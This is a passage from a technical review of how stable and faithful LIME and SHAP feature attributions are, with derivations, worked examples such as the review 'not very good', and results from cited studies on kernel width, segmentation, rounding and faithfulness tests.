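The CSI barely changes with the number of copies because its intervals widen when there are fewer. If the intervals are correct, fewer than 1% of pairs of runs give intervals that don't overlap, however small the sample. Attributions can therefore be imprecise and still have a high CSI. The CSI is low when runs differ by more than the regression's error estimate allows. This can happen with LIME because the variance formula for the intervals assumes that the kernel weights measure how noisy each copy is. The weights actually measure closeness to the instance being explained, so the formula gives intervals that are too narrow when the weights are very uneven.

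Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a model that predicted whether loan applicants would repay. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant, keeping seven variables each time. With the same model and applicant, one choice of kernel width and penalty gave high scores on both indices, while another gave clearly different explanations from run to run. Each check took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, which is fast enough for an auditor but slow for someone waiting for the next item to label.

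For a user who is reading a ranked list, it may be more helpful to know how far down the ranking can be trusted. Conti and colleagues treat each attribution as a distribution over reruns and measure how little two distributions overlap, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $s$ and centres a distance $\Delta$ apart, their measure is

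$$\frac{2\Phi(u)-1}{\Phi(u)},\qquad u=\frac{\Delta}{2s}$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $u$. The gap between attributions matters only relative to their spread. "Good" and "very" score 0.69 with 100 copies and 0.99 with 1,000. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top components that are all separated from each other by at least a chosen threshold.

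This definition is incomplete too. With 100 copies, the top two words pass because "not" and "good" are far apart, even though "very" replaces "good" in a quarter of runs. Someone reading a shortened list also needs to know how far the last component shown is from the first one left out.

Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. When the predictor was a random forest, SHAP's $k$-stability was at least as high as LIME's on every input in two of the datasets, and on 74% and 96% of inputs in the other two. In the first two datasets, SHAP used so many samples that its attributions were nearly identical across runs. For both methods, components near the top of the ranking were generally better separated than those near the bottom.

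Results for LIME vary a good deal across other studies. *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports a Jaccard overlap of 0.79 for standard LIME on one medical-sized table, with a neural network as the predictor. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, with the patches held fixed, and found an average Kendall's $W$ of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to a Spearman correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs. The figure covers only the ten patches with the largest average attributions, where runs agree most easily.

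### How a narrow kernel wastes samples

The standard error above assumes that every copy counts equally. When the kernel gives some copies much more weight than others, a rough guide to how many copies the fit is really using is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\pi_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\pi_i^2}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight of copy $i$. If all the weights are equal, this is $N$. If one copy has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1.

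Tan and colleagues trace much of LIME's instability on images to this effect. With Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, a copy missing $m$ patches has weight $e^{-16m}$. In an image with 20 patches, a typical copy is missing ten and has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only 2 copies in 100,000 are missing one patch or none. Of 1,000 copies, the one closest to the original will probably be missing about three patches, which gives it a weight of around $10^{-21}$.

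Weights this small affect LIME's explanations because its ridge penalty doesn't shrink with them. Without the penalty, multiplying all the weights by the same factor would leave the least-squares fit unchanged. With it, the penalty becomes far larger than the weighted errors it is supposed to balance, so the regression minimises the total by setting every attribution almost to zero. The order of the patches then depends on which ones happened to be missing from the few closest copies, and this changes with every run.

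Tan and colleagues found that removing the penalty made LIME somewhat more stable, but the regression still had too few usable copies. For 20 patches, the effective sample size grows by only about one for every million copies drawn. Giving all copies equal weight helped more than removing the penalty.

In one example, two runs with different seeds each used 16,384 copies of the same image, yet their Jaccard overlap was below 0.4. Across 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten runs on each, the overlap between the top 20 patches was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies. If an image has 40 patches, two random lists of 20 would score about 0.33, so this is not much better than chance. At this width, $R^2$ was also close to zero because the surrogate returned nearly the same number for every copy.

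These results depend on the choice of distance. Tan and colleagues ran the LIME package but explicitly switched it from cosine to Euclidean distance, citing the original paper's advice for images. *LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter, confirms that Ribeiro and colleagues recommended cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. Under the package's default weights, which Garreau and Mardaoui analyse, distant copies count for far more:

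| 20 patches, width 0.25 | Euclidean distance (Tan and colleagues) | Cosine distance (package default) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a copy missing 10 patches | $10^{-70}$ | 0.50 |
| Effective size of 1,000 random copies | about 1 | about 890 |
| Effect of the penalty | pushes attributions almost to zero | shrinks them by about 1% |

The package's extra factor of two in the kernel raises the Euclidean weight to about $10^{-35}$, which is still far too small to matter. The small-weight analysis is correct for the combination that Tan and colleagues studied, and it applies to anyone who uses the original paper's distance with the package's width. Users who keep the default settings have the opposite problem, because nearby copies get hardly more weight than distant ones.

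### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Garreau and his co-authors proved that LIME's attributions settle as the number of copies grows, in separate papers on images, text and tables. For images, let $\hat{w}_N$ be the list of attributions from $N$ copies and let the predictor's output lie between 0 and 1. Garreau and Mardaoui show that there is a fixed list $w^*$ such that

$$\Pr\bigl(\lVert\hat{w}_N-w^*\rVert\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le\eta\quad\text{whenever}\quad N\gtrsim\frac{d^7e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

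Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error, $\eta$ is the chance of exceeding it, $d$ is the number of patches, $\sigma$ is the kernel width, and $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to a constant factor". The limit $w^*$ depends on the predictor, the input and LIME's settings, so changing the kernel width generally changes the limit. An explanation can be close to $w^*$ even if $w^*$ describes the predictor poorly.

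Halving the error takes four times as many copies, as with the standard error. The bound rises steeply with the number of components and even more steeply as the width shrinks. Mardaoui and Garreau's corresponding bound for text contains $d^9e^{10/\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the number of distinct words. Garreau and Mardaoui think the better rate for images comes from the proof and don't recommend using fewer copies for images.

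These formulas give sample sizes too large to use in practice. At the default width of 0.25, the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ alone is about $6\times10^{27}$. Garreau and von Luxburg give all the constants for tables. With ten columns, four bins per column, the default width, an acceptable error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their theorem requires more than $10^{20}$ copies. In practice, LIME can work well with far fewer. When Garreau and Mardaoui ran it five times on a handwritten digit with 1,000 copies each, the attributions were close to the values their theory predicted. The theorems give a number of copies that is certain to be enough, but they don't establish the minimum.

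Tan and colleagues overlook this distinction when they conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples than their alternative, which draws nearby copies directly. Their bound for LIME with Euclidean distance contains $2^{8d}$, while their bound for the alternative has no such factor. Comparing two upper bounds can't establish their conclusion, because the bound for LIME might be loose. The effective sample size is better evidence for it, because it directly measures how little each copy contributes at that width.

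The theorems also leave out the ridge penalty and the limit $k$ on the number of components. The penalty is negligible at the default settings. The limit matters more, because when two components have close attributions, a tiny change in those attributions can replace one component on the list with the other.

### Sources of variation other than the masks

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), describes three kinds of uncertainty in LIME. The explanation can vary because LIME samples at random. It can also change with settings such as the sample size and how far the perturbed copies lie from the input. Finally, the explanation can make the predictor look credible for some inputs but not for others.

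For the first two, they generated artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions using the first three features, and within each region a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, picked one point in each region and ran LIME 100 times on each point, recording the top three features. LIME selected different features in different runs. In three of the regions, it mostly selected the features that divided the data over those that mattered locally. For one of these points, they sampled copies ten times closer to the input, and LIME then selected the local features.

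Drawing more copies would not have fixed that, because at the wider setting LIME was explaining the forest's behaviour over a larger neighbourhood. More copies would have made it pick the wrong features more consistently. One weakness of the experiment is that Zhang and colleagues knew which features had generated the labels, but not which ones the forest had learned to use.

Their example of the third kind of uncertainty is a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% test accuracy. In 100 runs on one post, LIME consistently selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which made the classifier look sensible. On another post, the words it selected were uninformative. The explanations do differ, but calling this uncertainty seems questionable. The classifier may well have relied on meaningless words for the second post, in which case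 LIME's explanation was accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME kept choosing the same five features: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. The researchers considered these explanations trustworthy because the results were consistent. Consistency is good evidence that sampling error was small, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the forest uses race, and weaker still about COMPAS itself, which they had no access to.

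The predictor also affects how stable LIME is. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured LIME's VSI for two kinds of classifier, one of them a neural network, trained on the same records of business processes. The VSI scores for the two classifiers were only loosely correlated across datasets (Spearman correlation of 0.43). LIME tended to be less stable on datasets with more distinct sequences of events, but this correlation was weak for the neural network (−0.32) and almost absent for the other classifier (−0.09).

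For images, the division into patches can matter more than any of the factors above. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sort scanned pages into 16 categories and ran LIME on invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, with boxes around text found by a character-recognition program and with a plain grid. They kept the regions fixed for each page and reran LIME with different masks.

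| Regions | Spearman correlation between runs | Surrogate's $R^2$ | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

The insertion score is high if the predictor's confidence rises quickly as the top regions appear on a blank page. The deletion score is low if confidence falls quickly as those regions disappear from the original.

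Telnoff and colleagues explain the differences in stability mainly by the number of regions, since more regions mean more attributions to estimate from the same number of copies. When they divided the space around the text boxes into finer and finer grids, the correlation between runs fell from 0.875 with a single background region to 0.615 with a 30 by 10 grid. Explanations for pages with fewer regions also became stable with fewer copies.

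The kernel may account for part of this effect. Telnoff and colleagues used Euclidean distance, a fixed width of 1 and no penalty. Their formula for the kernel uses the distance itself, whereas LIME's package squares it. If their code also squares it, 1,000 copies have an effective sample size of about 390 with 16 regions but only about 3 with 100 regions. Repeating the test with a width that grows with the number of regions would show how much of the effect comes from the segmentation.

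The 4 × 4 grid was the most stable but not the most accurate. Text boxes did better on both insertion and deletion, probably because a large grid square combines decisive text with empty paper. The choice of regions also affects which faults a user can find. Many pages in this dataset carry an identification code that reveals the category, a confounder that earlier work had exposed. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand and found that the text-box explanations ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, SLIC ranked the code in the top five regions only 5 times, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. This comparison favours text boxes because the 15 pages were chosen by the text-box result. Still, a user who sees the code ranked 39th is unlikely to correct it.

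Telnoff and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues, held the regions fixed between runs to isolate the effect of the masks. In ordinary use, a segmentation algorithm with a random step may draw different regions each time, so the attributions from two runs may not refer to the same ones.

### Nearly identical inputs

Drawing more samples can fix poor rerun stability, but it won't always fix poor input robustness. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that, on a two-dimensional dataset, LIME and SHAP explanations varied little between neighbouring points for a linear classifier but considerably for a neural network. When they added slight noise to a handwritten digit, the predicted probability barely changed, but some explanations, including LIME's, changed dramatically. Methods that query the predictor on altered copies of the input were generally less robust than gradient-based methods.

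Some of that difference may be sampling error. LIME normally draws new copies for each input, so its explanations of $x$ and $x'$ would differ a little even if the two inputs were identical. Since the robustness estimate divides by the distance between the inputs, a small random difference can produce a very large estimate when they are very close. Searching for the largest ratio makes this worse because the search tends to find draws where the random difference is large. To separate sampling error from the effect of changing the input, one can average several runs for each input, or at least check that explanations differ more between inputs than between reruns on the same input.

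A worst-case search may also be the wrong test for data that is only slightly inaccurate. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) instead add random noise in proportion to each value, to imitate small errors such as a rounded income. Their score is 1 if the explanation doesn't change and 0 if it changes by at least its own size. Changes to the top features count most. With 20 features, the top five carry 63.5% of the weight.

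None of these scores shows whether the explanation should have changed. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first split separates a value of 2.99 from one of 3.01. The two inputs go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features, so correct explanations of them should differ. But if the predictor is smooth near both inputs, a sudden change in the explanation is suspicious. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* supports this by proving a link between the robustness of several explanation methods and the probability that the predictor is locally smooth.

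LIME for tables can get both cases wrong because it groups feature values into bins. If 2.99 and 3.01 are in the same bin, both inputs get the same explanation even though the tree treats them differently. If a bin ends at 3, the explanation can jump there even though the predictor is smooth.

Averaging over a wider neighbourhood makes explanations more robust but less local. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this for a version of LIME that adds bell-curve noise to continuous inputs. The change in the explanation is at most

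$$\frac{G}{2\tau}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

where $G$ is the steepest slope of the predictor and $\tau$ is the spread of the noise. Halving the spread doubles the change that the theorem allows. A steep predictor also gets a weaker guarantee, which is reasonable, since its behaviour can really differ between nearby inputs.

In an interactive loop, a user may also compare explanations of the same input before and after retraining. The predictor has changed, so the explanation may change too, but some of the change will be sampling error. Suppose a user objects to "good" in the example above, and its attribution falls from 0.05 to 0 after retraining. If each explanation used 100 copies, the difference has a standard error of about 0.05, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 copies, the standard error is 0.016, and the user has fairly good evidence that the attribution really fell.

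## How a stable explanation can still misrepresent the model

As LIME draws more perturbed copies of the input, its attributions converge to fixed values, but those values can still misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

### What LIME converges to

For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg worked out exactly where the attributions settle if LIME uses no penalty and no limit $k$. With $d$ columns and $B$ bins per column, the attribution of column $j$ approaches

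$$w_j^*=\frac{Bc}{(Bc-1)\,c^{d}}\Bigl(Bc\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f]-\mathbb{E}[\pi f]\Bigr),\qquad c=\frac1B+\Bigl(1-\frac1B\Bigr)e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the copies LIME could draw, $\pi$ is a copy's kernel weight, $f$ is the predictor's output on it, and $z_j$ is 1 if column $j$ stayed in its original bin. The formula is easier to read after some rearranging:

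$$w_j^*=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f\mid z_j=0]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average in which each copy counts according to its weight. The attribution is the predictor's average output when the column stays in its bin, minus its average output when the column moves to another bin.

Some of the consequences are reassuring. If the predictor never uses a column, the two averages are equal and the attribution is zero. If the predictor is linear, each attribution is proportional to the column's true coefficient $a_j$:

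$$w_j^*=a_j\,(m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}})$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the mean of the values LIME draws from the original bin and $m_{\text{out}}$ is the average of the means of the other bins.

However, the bracket can be zero. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and a row has the value 1. With four bins, the row falls in the bin from 0 to 5, which has a mean of 2.5. The other three means average −0.83, so the attribution is $3.33a_j$. With five bins, the row falls in the middle bin, from −2 to 2. That bin's mean is 0, and the other four means also average 0, so the attribution is zero however large $a_j$ is. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment on a linear predictor with ten columns, and going from four bins to five pushed every attribution close to zero.

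A zero here means that the column's value is about average. Users are likely to conclude, wrongly, that the predictor ignores the column. LIME's default of four bins has no middle bin, but the means can still balance if the data is skewed.

The kernel width doesn't affect the attributions of a linear predictor, but it can change the sign of other predictors' attributions, as Garreau and von Luxburg found with a model of wine quality. They also state that all attributions shrink to zero as the width does. That can't follow from their formula, which gives a linear predictor the same attributions at every width, so the shrinkage in their experiments probably comes from the ridge penalty.

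An explanation can also give a nonzero attribution to a column that has no local effect, if the predictor is flat around the input but not elsewhere. Suppose a predictor with two columns returns 1 if both are in their top bin and 0 otherwise, and the row to be explained has the first column in its top bin and the second in its bottom bin. The predictor returns 0, and changing the first column alone would leave it at 0. But a quarter of the copies that keep the first column in its top bin get an output of 1, and none of the other copies do. If the copies are weighted equally, the first column gets an attribution of +0.25. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in decision trees and kernel models. They expect it to be less visible with many columns, because an input is then less likely to line up with a distant region.

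### A stable attribution with the wrong sign

For the review "not very good", changing the kernel width can reverse an attribution. As before, the predictor returns 0.2 if "not" and "good" are both present, 0.9 if "good" appears without "not", and 0.5 if "good" is absent. This time, LIME uses the kernel from the original paper with squared Euclidean distance, which is the number of missing words.

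Each missing word multiplies a copy's weight by $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$. LIME keeps or removes each word by coin flip, so weighting the copies this way has the same effect as flipping a biased coin and giving every copy equal weight. Tan and colleagues proved this equivalence. The chance of keeping a word is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

When "good" is present, "not" accompanies it with probability $p$, so the average output is $0.2p+0.9(1-p)=0.9-0.7p$. When "good" is absent, the output is always 0.5. The attribution of "good" is the difference:

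$$w_{\text{good}}=0.4-0.7p$$

The attribution is zero when $p=4/7$, or $\sigma=1/\sqrt{\ln(4/3)}\approx1.86$. It is negative for smaller widths and positive for larger ones. The same reasoning gives $-0.7p$ for "not" and zero for "very".

| Kernel width | Chance of keeping each word | "not" | "good" | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | −0.70 | −0.30 | close to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | −0.69 | −0.29 | 0.98 |
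| 1 | 0.73 | −0.51 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
| 1.86 | 0.57 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.53 | −0.37 | +0.03 | 0.53 |
| unlimited | 0.50 | −0.35 | +0.05 | 0.51 |

In the actual review, the word "good" lowers the score by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2. A user who sees a positive bar for "good" would conclude that it raises the score. With a very wide kernel, more samples don't correct this and only make the runs agree more closely on +0.05.

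The positive number correctly measures how much "good" adds on average over all eight versions of the text. But the user asked about this review, and nothing on the screen indicates that LIME reports an average instead.

A narrow kernel gives the right sign here. As the kernel narrows, each attribution approaches the effect of deleting only that word. But the surrogate also becomes useless far from the original text. In the limit, it gives the empty text a score of 1.2, although a probability cannot exceed 1. On inputs with many components, a narrow kernel also leaves LIME with very few usable copies, so the user may have to choose between stable attributions that don't measure the effect of deleting a single component and unstable ones that do.

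Mardaoui and Garreau found that the sign of a word's attribution in a real document depended on the kernel width. The attribution of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The LIME package's default is equivalent to 0.25, so a user of the default settings would always see a positive attribution. Nobody knows which sign describes the predictor better in this case.

Sign changes don't seem to be rare. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on German credit data with 20 columns. When they halved LIME's width, a fifth of the attributions changed sign. Some of these were probably close to zero and could have changed sign between two runs at the same width, but they don't report that comparison.

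A weighted sum of single words cannot express an interaction at any kernel width, and it misses some interactions completely. If a predictor returns 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise, its average output is 0.5 with or without either word. When all samples are weighted equally, both attributions therefore converge to zero, even though the output depends only on those two words.

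### Copies that are far away or unrealistic

LIME's copies of a photograph are far from the original, with about half of the patches missing. Each patch either keeps its original pixels or takes the replacement, so LIME tests changes to a patch in only one direction. For example, suppose a predictor's output equals the brightness of one patch, which is 0.5 in the photograph. LIME gives that patch an attribution of +0.5 if the replacement is black, −0.5 if it is white, and 0 if it is the patch's own mean colour. Each attribution is correct as a comparison with its replacement, but a heatmap that doesn't mention the replacement doesn't show what the patch was compared with.

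Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, found that on tabular data LIME can describe the predictor's overall shape instead of its behaviour near the input. They trained a random forest to separate two interlocking crescents of points, ran LIME on three points in different places, and drew the line where each surrogate's output crosses 0.5. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's own boundary ran in different directions near the three points. Narrowing the kernel helped, but not enough to match the nearby boundary. Laugel and colleagues attribute this to LIME's sampling, which draws perturbed copies from the whole range of the data, so that features that matter everywhere obscure those that matter only near the input.

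Because LIME samples each column separately, some of its rows are unrealistic. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) tested this on census data about adults' incomes. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's rows, compared with 10.1% of held-back real rows. LIME's surrogate had a mean squared error of 0.0172 on held-back real rows. The error fell to 0.0064 when the researchers fitted the surrogate to rows sampled jointly, which keeps the relationships between columns.

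The broken relationships between columns may not be the cause. In the same experiment, the researchers shuffled every column of real values independently, which also breaks those relationships, but the detector flagged only 4.8% of the rows and the surrogate's error hardly changed. LIME's copies differ from the shuffled rows in other ways, including how widely they spread, and the study doesn't separate these causes. The detector may also be poor at noticing impossible combinations of ordinary values.

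People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, for example to make a biased predictor look harmless.

### Credit for columns that the prediction didn't use

LIME for tables gives zero to a column that the predictor never uses. Amoukou and Brunel looked at columns that the predictor uses for some rows but not for the one being explained. Their simplest predictor has six columns, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

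$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x_1+x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ x_3+x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0\end{cases}$$

For a row with a negative $x_6$, the output is $x_1+x_2$, so small changes to $x_3$ and $x_4$ have no effect. The fifth column does not affect the output for any row.

Amoukou and Brunel proved that $x_3$ and $x_4$ still get nonzero Shapley values. A Shapley value averages over every order of adding the columns. In half of the orders, $x_3$ comes before $x_6$. The sign of $x_6$ is then still unknown, so $x_3$ has a 50% chance of being used, and adding it changes the expected output by $0.5x_3$. In the other half, adding $x_3$ changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore $0.25x_3$, while that of $x_1$ is $0.75x_1$. In a row with $x_1=0.2$ and $x_3=0.8$, the unused column $x_3$ gets 0.20 and the used column $x_1$ gets 0.15. This result does not come from sampling error, nor from correlations, since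 the columns are independent.

LIME does worse on this predictor. At the default width with six columns, moving to another bin reduces a copy's weight by only 14%, so $x_6$ stays negative in about 52% of the weighted copies and turns positive in 48%. LIME therefore explains a nearly equal mixture of the two formulas, even though only one produced the prediction.

The experiments agree with this calculation. Over 50 runs, Amoukou and Brunel checked how many of the two columns in use appeared among each method's top two, excluding $x_6$. LIME's rate was 53%, close to the 50% expected from picking two of the four columns at random. They report a surprisingly low 41% for Shapley values. Ranking the columns by the exact values above would get about 80% right, so Shapley values do misrank columns, but may do so less often than the reported figure suggests.

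Amoukou and Brunel want a local attribution to identify what mattered for this row, and both methods fail by that standard. The extra credit for $x_3$ seems reasonable for someone who wants to know what the predictor can use, since $x_3$ would matter if $x_6$ changed sign and both methods deliberately consider such changes. A user who marks $x_3$ as irrelevant would be objecting to a column that played no part in the prediction on the screen, although the predictor uses it for other rows.

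### Rounding a column

An explanation that mentions "age" describes the age column as someone prepared it, which may differ from a person's actual age. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested how much this preparation matters for a random forest that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. Patel left the forest unchanged but rounded every age to the middle of its bin before the forest received it, using three, five or ten bins of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. With three equal-width bins, for example, every age under 41 became 29.

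Patel then used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions under all six kinds of rounding. Patel also reran both methods on the original ages, changing only the random seed, to measure how much the attributions vary by chance.

| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of rounding that moved age's attribution more than a rerun did | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Size of the movement relative to a rerun | 2.4 to 59 times | 0.06 to 3.2 times |
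| Lowest median rank correlation with the original explanation | 0.979 | 0.986 |

Without the reruns, all six LIME results would have looked like effects of rounding. The small LIME ratios mean that someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs couldn't have told the effect of rounding from noise. They don't mean that rounding had no effect, because Patel used the same random draws before and after rounding.

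The change barely showed in ordinary checks on the forest. At most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, and the area under the ROC curve never fell below 0.910, from 0.914 originally. Yet depending on the rounding, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in KernelSHAP's attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same. The order of the columns hardly changed, so a user who read only the top three would have noticed nothing, but one who wanted to know how much age mattered could have got a different answer.

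KernelSHAP may still have been faithful despite these changes. Patel proves that explaining the forest with rounding built in is the same as explaining the original forest on a rounded input, compared with rounded background data. The input was different, so a faithful explanation could be different too. LIME's smaller response may not be a strength. Shapley values have to add up to the change in the output, so any shift must show up in the columns' values, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. LIME also fits a straight line across the steps that rounding creates, which may smooth them out.

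### Measuring faithfulness

The most convenient measure is the $R^2$ that the LIME package already computes:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,(f_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,(f_i-\bar f)^2}$$

where $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the outputs of the predictor and the surrogate on copy $i$, and $\bar f$ is the predictor's weighted average output. A low value is a useful warning. In the table for "not very good", every width that gives "good" the wrong sign has an $R^2$ below 0.6. Low values also seem to be common. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) found that LIME's surrogate accounted for only 21.7% of the variation in an image classifier's probabilities.

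High fidelity on altered copies is weak evidence that an explanation is right about the input, although *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) takes it as a sign that the explanation can be trusted. A surrogate can fit LIME's copies almost perfectly and still be wrong about the input. Suppose an image has 20 patches, and the predictor's output rises by 0.05 for each visible patch up to 16 and then stays at 0.8. LIME removes half of the patches on average, so only around one copy in 800 has more than 16 left. The predictor is exactly linear on all the other copies, so the surrogate gives each patch +0.05, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. But removing any four or fewer patches from the real image doesn't change the output.

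Comparing the surrogate's output with the predictor's on the full image would reveal the problem, since the surrogate returns about 1.0 and the predictor returns 0.8. The LIME package provides the surrogate's output on the original input, so this check takes almost no extra work. However, it only catches errors that affect the total. KernelSHAP always passes because it forces the attributions to add up, yet it still gives "good" the wrong sign. Sarpong and Commey list this kind of sum check as one of several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness, and note that some methods pass it trivially.

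A stricter approach is to test the surrogate on new inputs that played no part in the fit. Tan and colleagues draw $m$ inputs from a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original and compute

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(f_i-g_i)^2}$$

A perfect surrogate scores 1. When the outputs are probabilities, a surrogate that is off by 0.3 everywhere still scores 0.92, so the score is better suited to comparing two surrogates than to deciding whether either is good enough. The score also depends on the radius. Laugel and colleagues measured how well LIME's surrogate reproduced the predictor's labels inside such a ball and found that it was significantly less accurate in small balls than in large ones.

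For a user who wants to know what would change the label, the area around the input may not be the right place to fit a surrogate. If every nearby copy gets the same label, the copies contain little information about where the label changes. Laugel and colleagues therefore searched for the closest point with a different label and fitted a surrogate to samples around that point. They still scored it around the original input:

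| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, narrower width | Samples around the nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The scores measure agreement on labels, which the boundary method is designed to achieve. LIME fits probabilities, so it could score badly and still describe small changes in the probability well.

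Even a good test on new inputs may not be enough to choose between explanations. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shuffling some or all of the columns before fitting changed the surrogate's coefficients, but its average error on real rows stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. In Patel's tests, LIME's median $R^2$ similarly stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 under every kind of rounding, including those that clearly changed age's attribution. When Patel turned LIME's binning back on, $R^2$ rose to about 0.62, but LIME was then explaining bins instead of ages.

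Deletion tests don't need a surrogate, but they have to replace the top components with some value, which raises the same difficulties as in LIME. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used deletion to rank more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking changed considerably depending on whether they replaced pixels with a fixed value, noise or something else.

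They also proved that the problem exists for linear predictors. Suppose one pixel has a coefficient of 2 and a brightness of 0.1, and another has a coefficient of 1 and a brightness of 0.9. Setting each to zero lowers the output by 0.2 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the second looks more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each changes the output by an average of 1.0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks more important. An explanation method therefore has an advantage if it removes features the same way the test does. LIME has this advantage if the test fills in missing patches the way LIME does.

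Picard and colleagues got a steadier ranking from insertion tests, which start from a blank image. But 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike anything in the training data, so the steadiness isn't very reassuring. None of the usual ways to replace a patch both removed its information and kept the image realistic. Researchers still rely on these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to compare methods, and uses two kinds of replacement because relying on one might give a misleading result.

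When deleting part of an image lowers the model's output, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliarity of the altered image. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two tests meant to separate these causes. ROAR retrains the predictor on the altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained predictor isn't the one the user is trying to understand. ROAD, a later test, fills the gaps with estimated content instead of retraining. Researchers developed it after finding that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class.

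A user who is about to correct a single component may need only a much smaller test: deleting that component and querying the predictor once. Deleting "good" from "not very good" raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, which contradicts the positive bar for "good". The test can miss a component's influence when another component has the same effect, such as "superb" in a review that also contains "wonderful". For an image, the result still depends on the replacement colour.

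## What a local explanation can establish about a model

An explanation condenses the predictor's behaviour into a few numbers, so two different predictors can share the same explanation even without sampling error. The table compares the predictor used so far for "not very good" with another that also ignores "very".

| | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Output with "not" and "good" | 0.2 | 0.2 |
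| Output with "not" but no "good" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Output with "good" but no "not" | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Output with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values of "not", "very", "good" | −0.35, 0, +0.05 | −0.35, 0, +0.05 |
| Effect of adding "good" to "not very" | −0.3 | +0.1 |

KernelSHAP gives identical results for the two predictors, including the base value of 0.5, even though "good" lowers the first predictor's score in this review and raises the second's. A fit with equal weights on all eight masks, as in the original LIME example, also gives both predictors these three attributions. Only the intercept differs (0.675 and 0.475), and LIME's usual display omits it.

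### Ruling out predictors

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, treat learning from an explanation as a process of elimination. The user starts with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of predictors that she considers possible, such as all decision trees. When she sees the output for the input $x_0$, she can discard every predictor that would have given a different output. When she sees the explanation, she can also discard those that would have had a different explanation:

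$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

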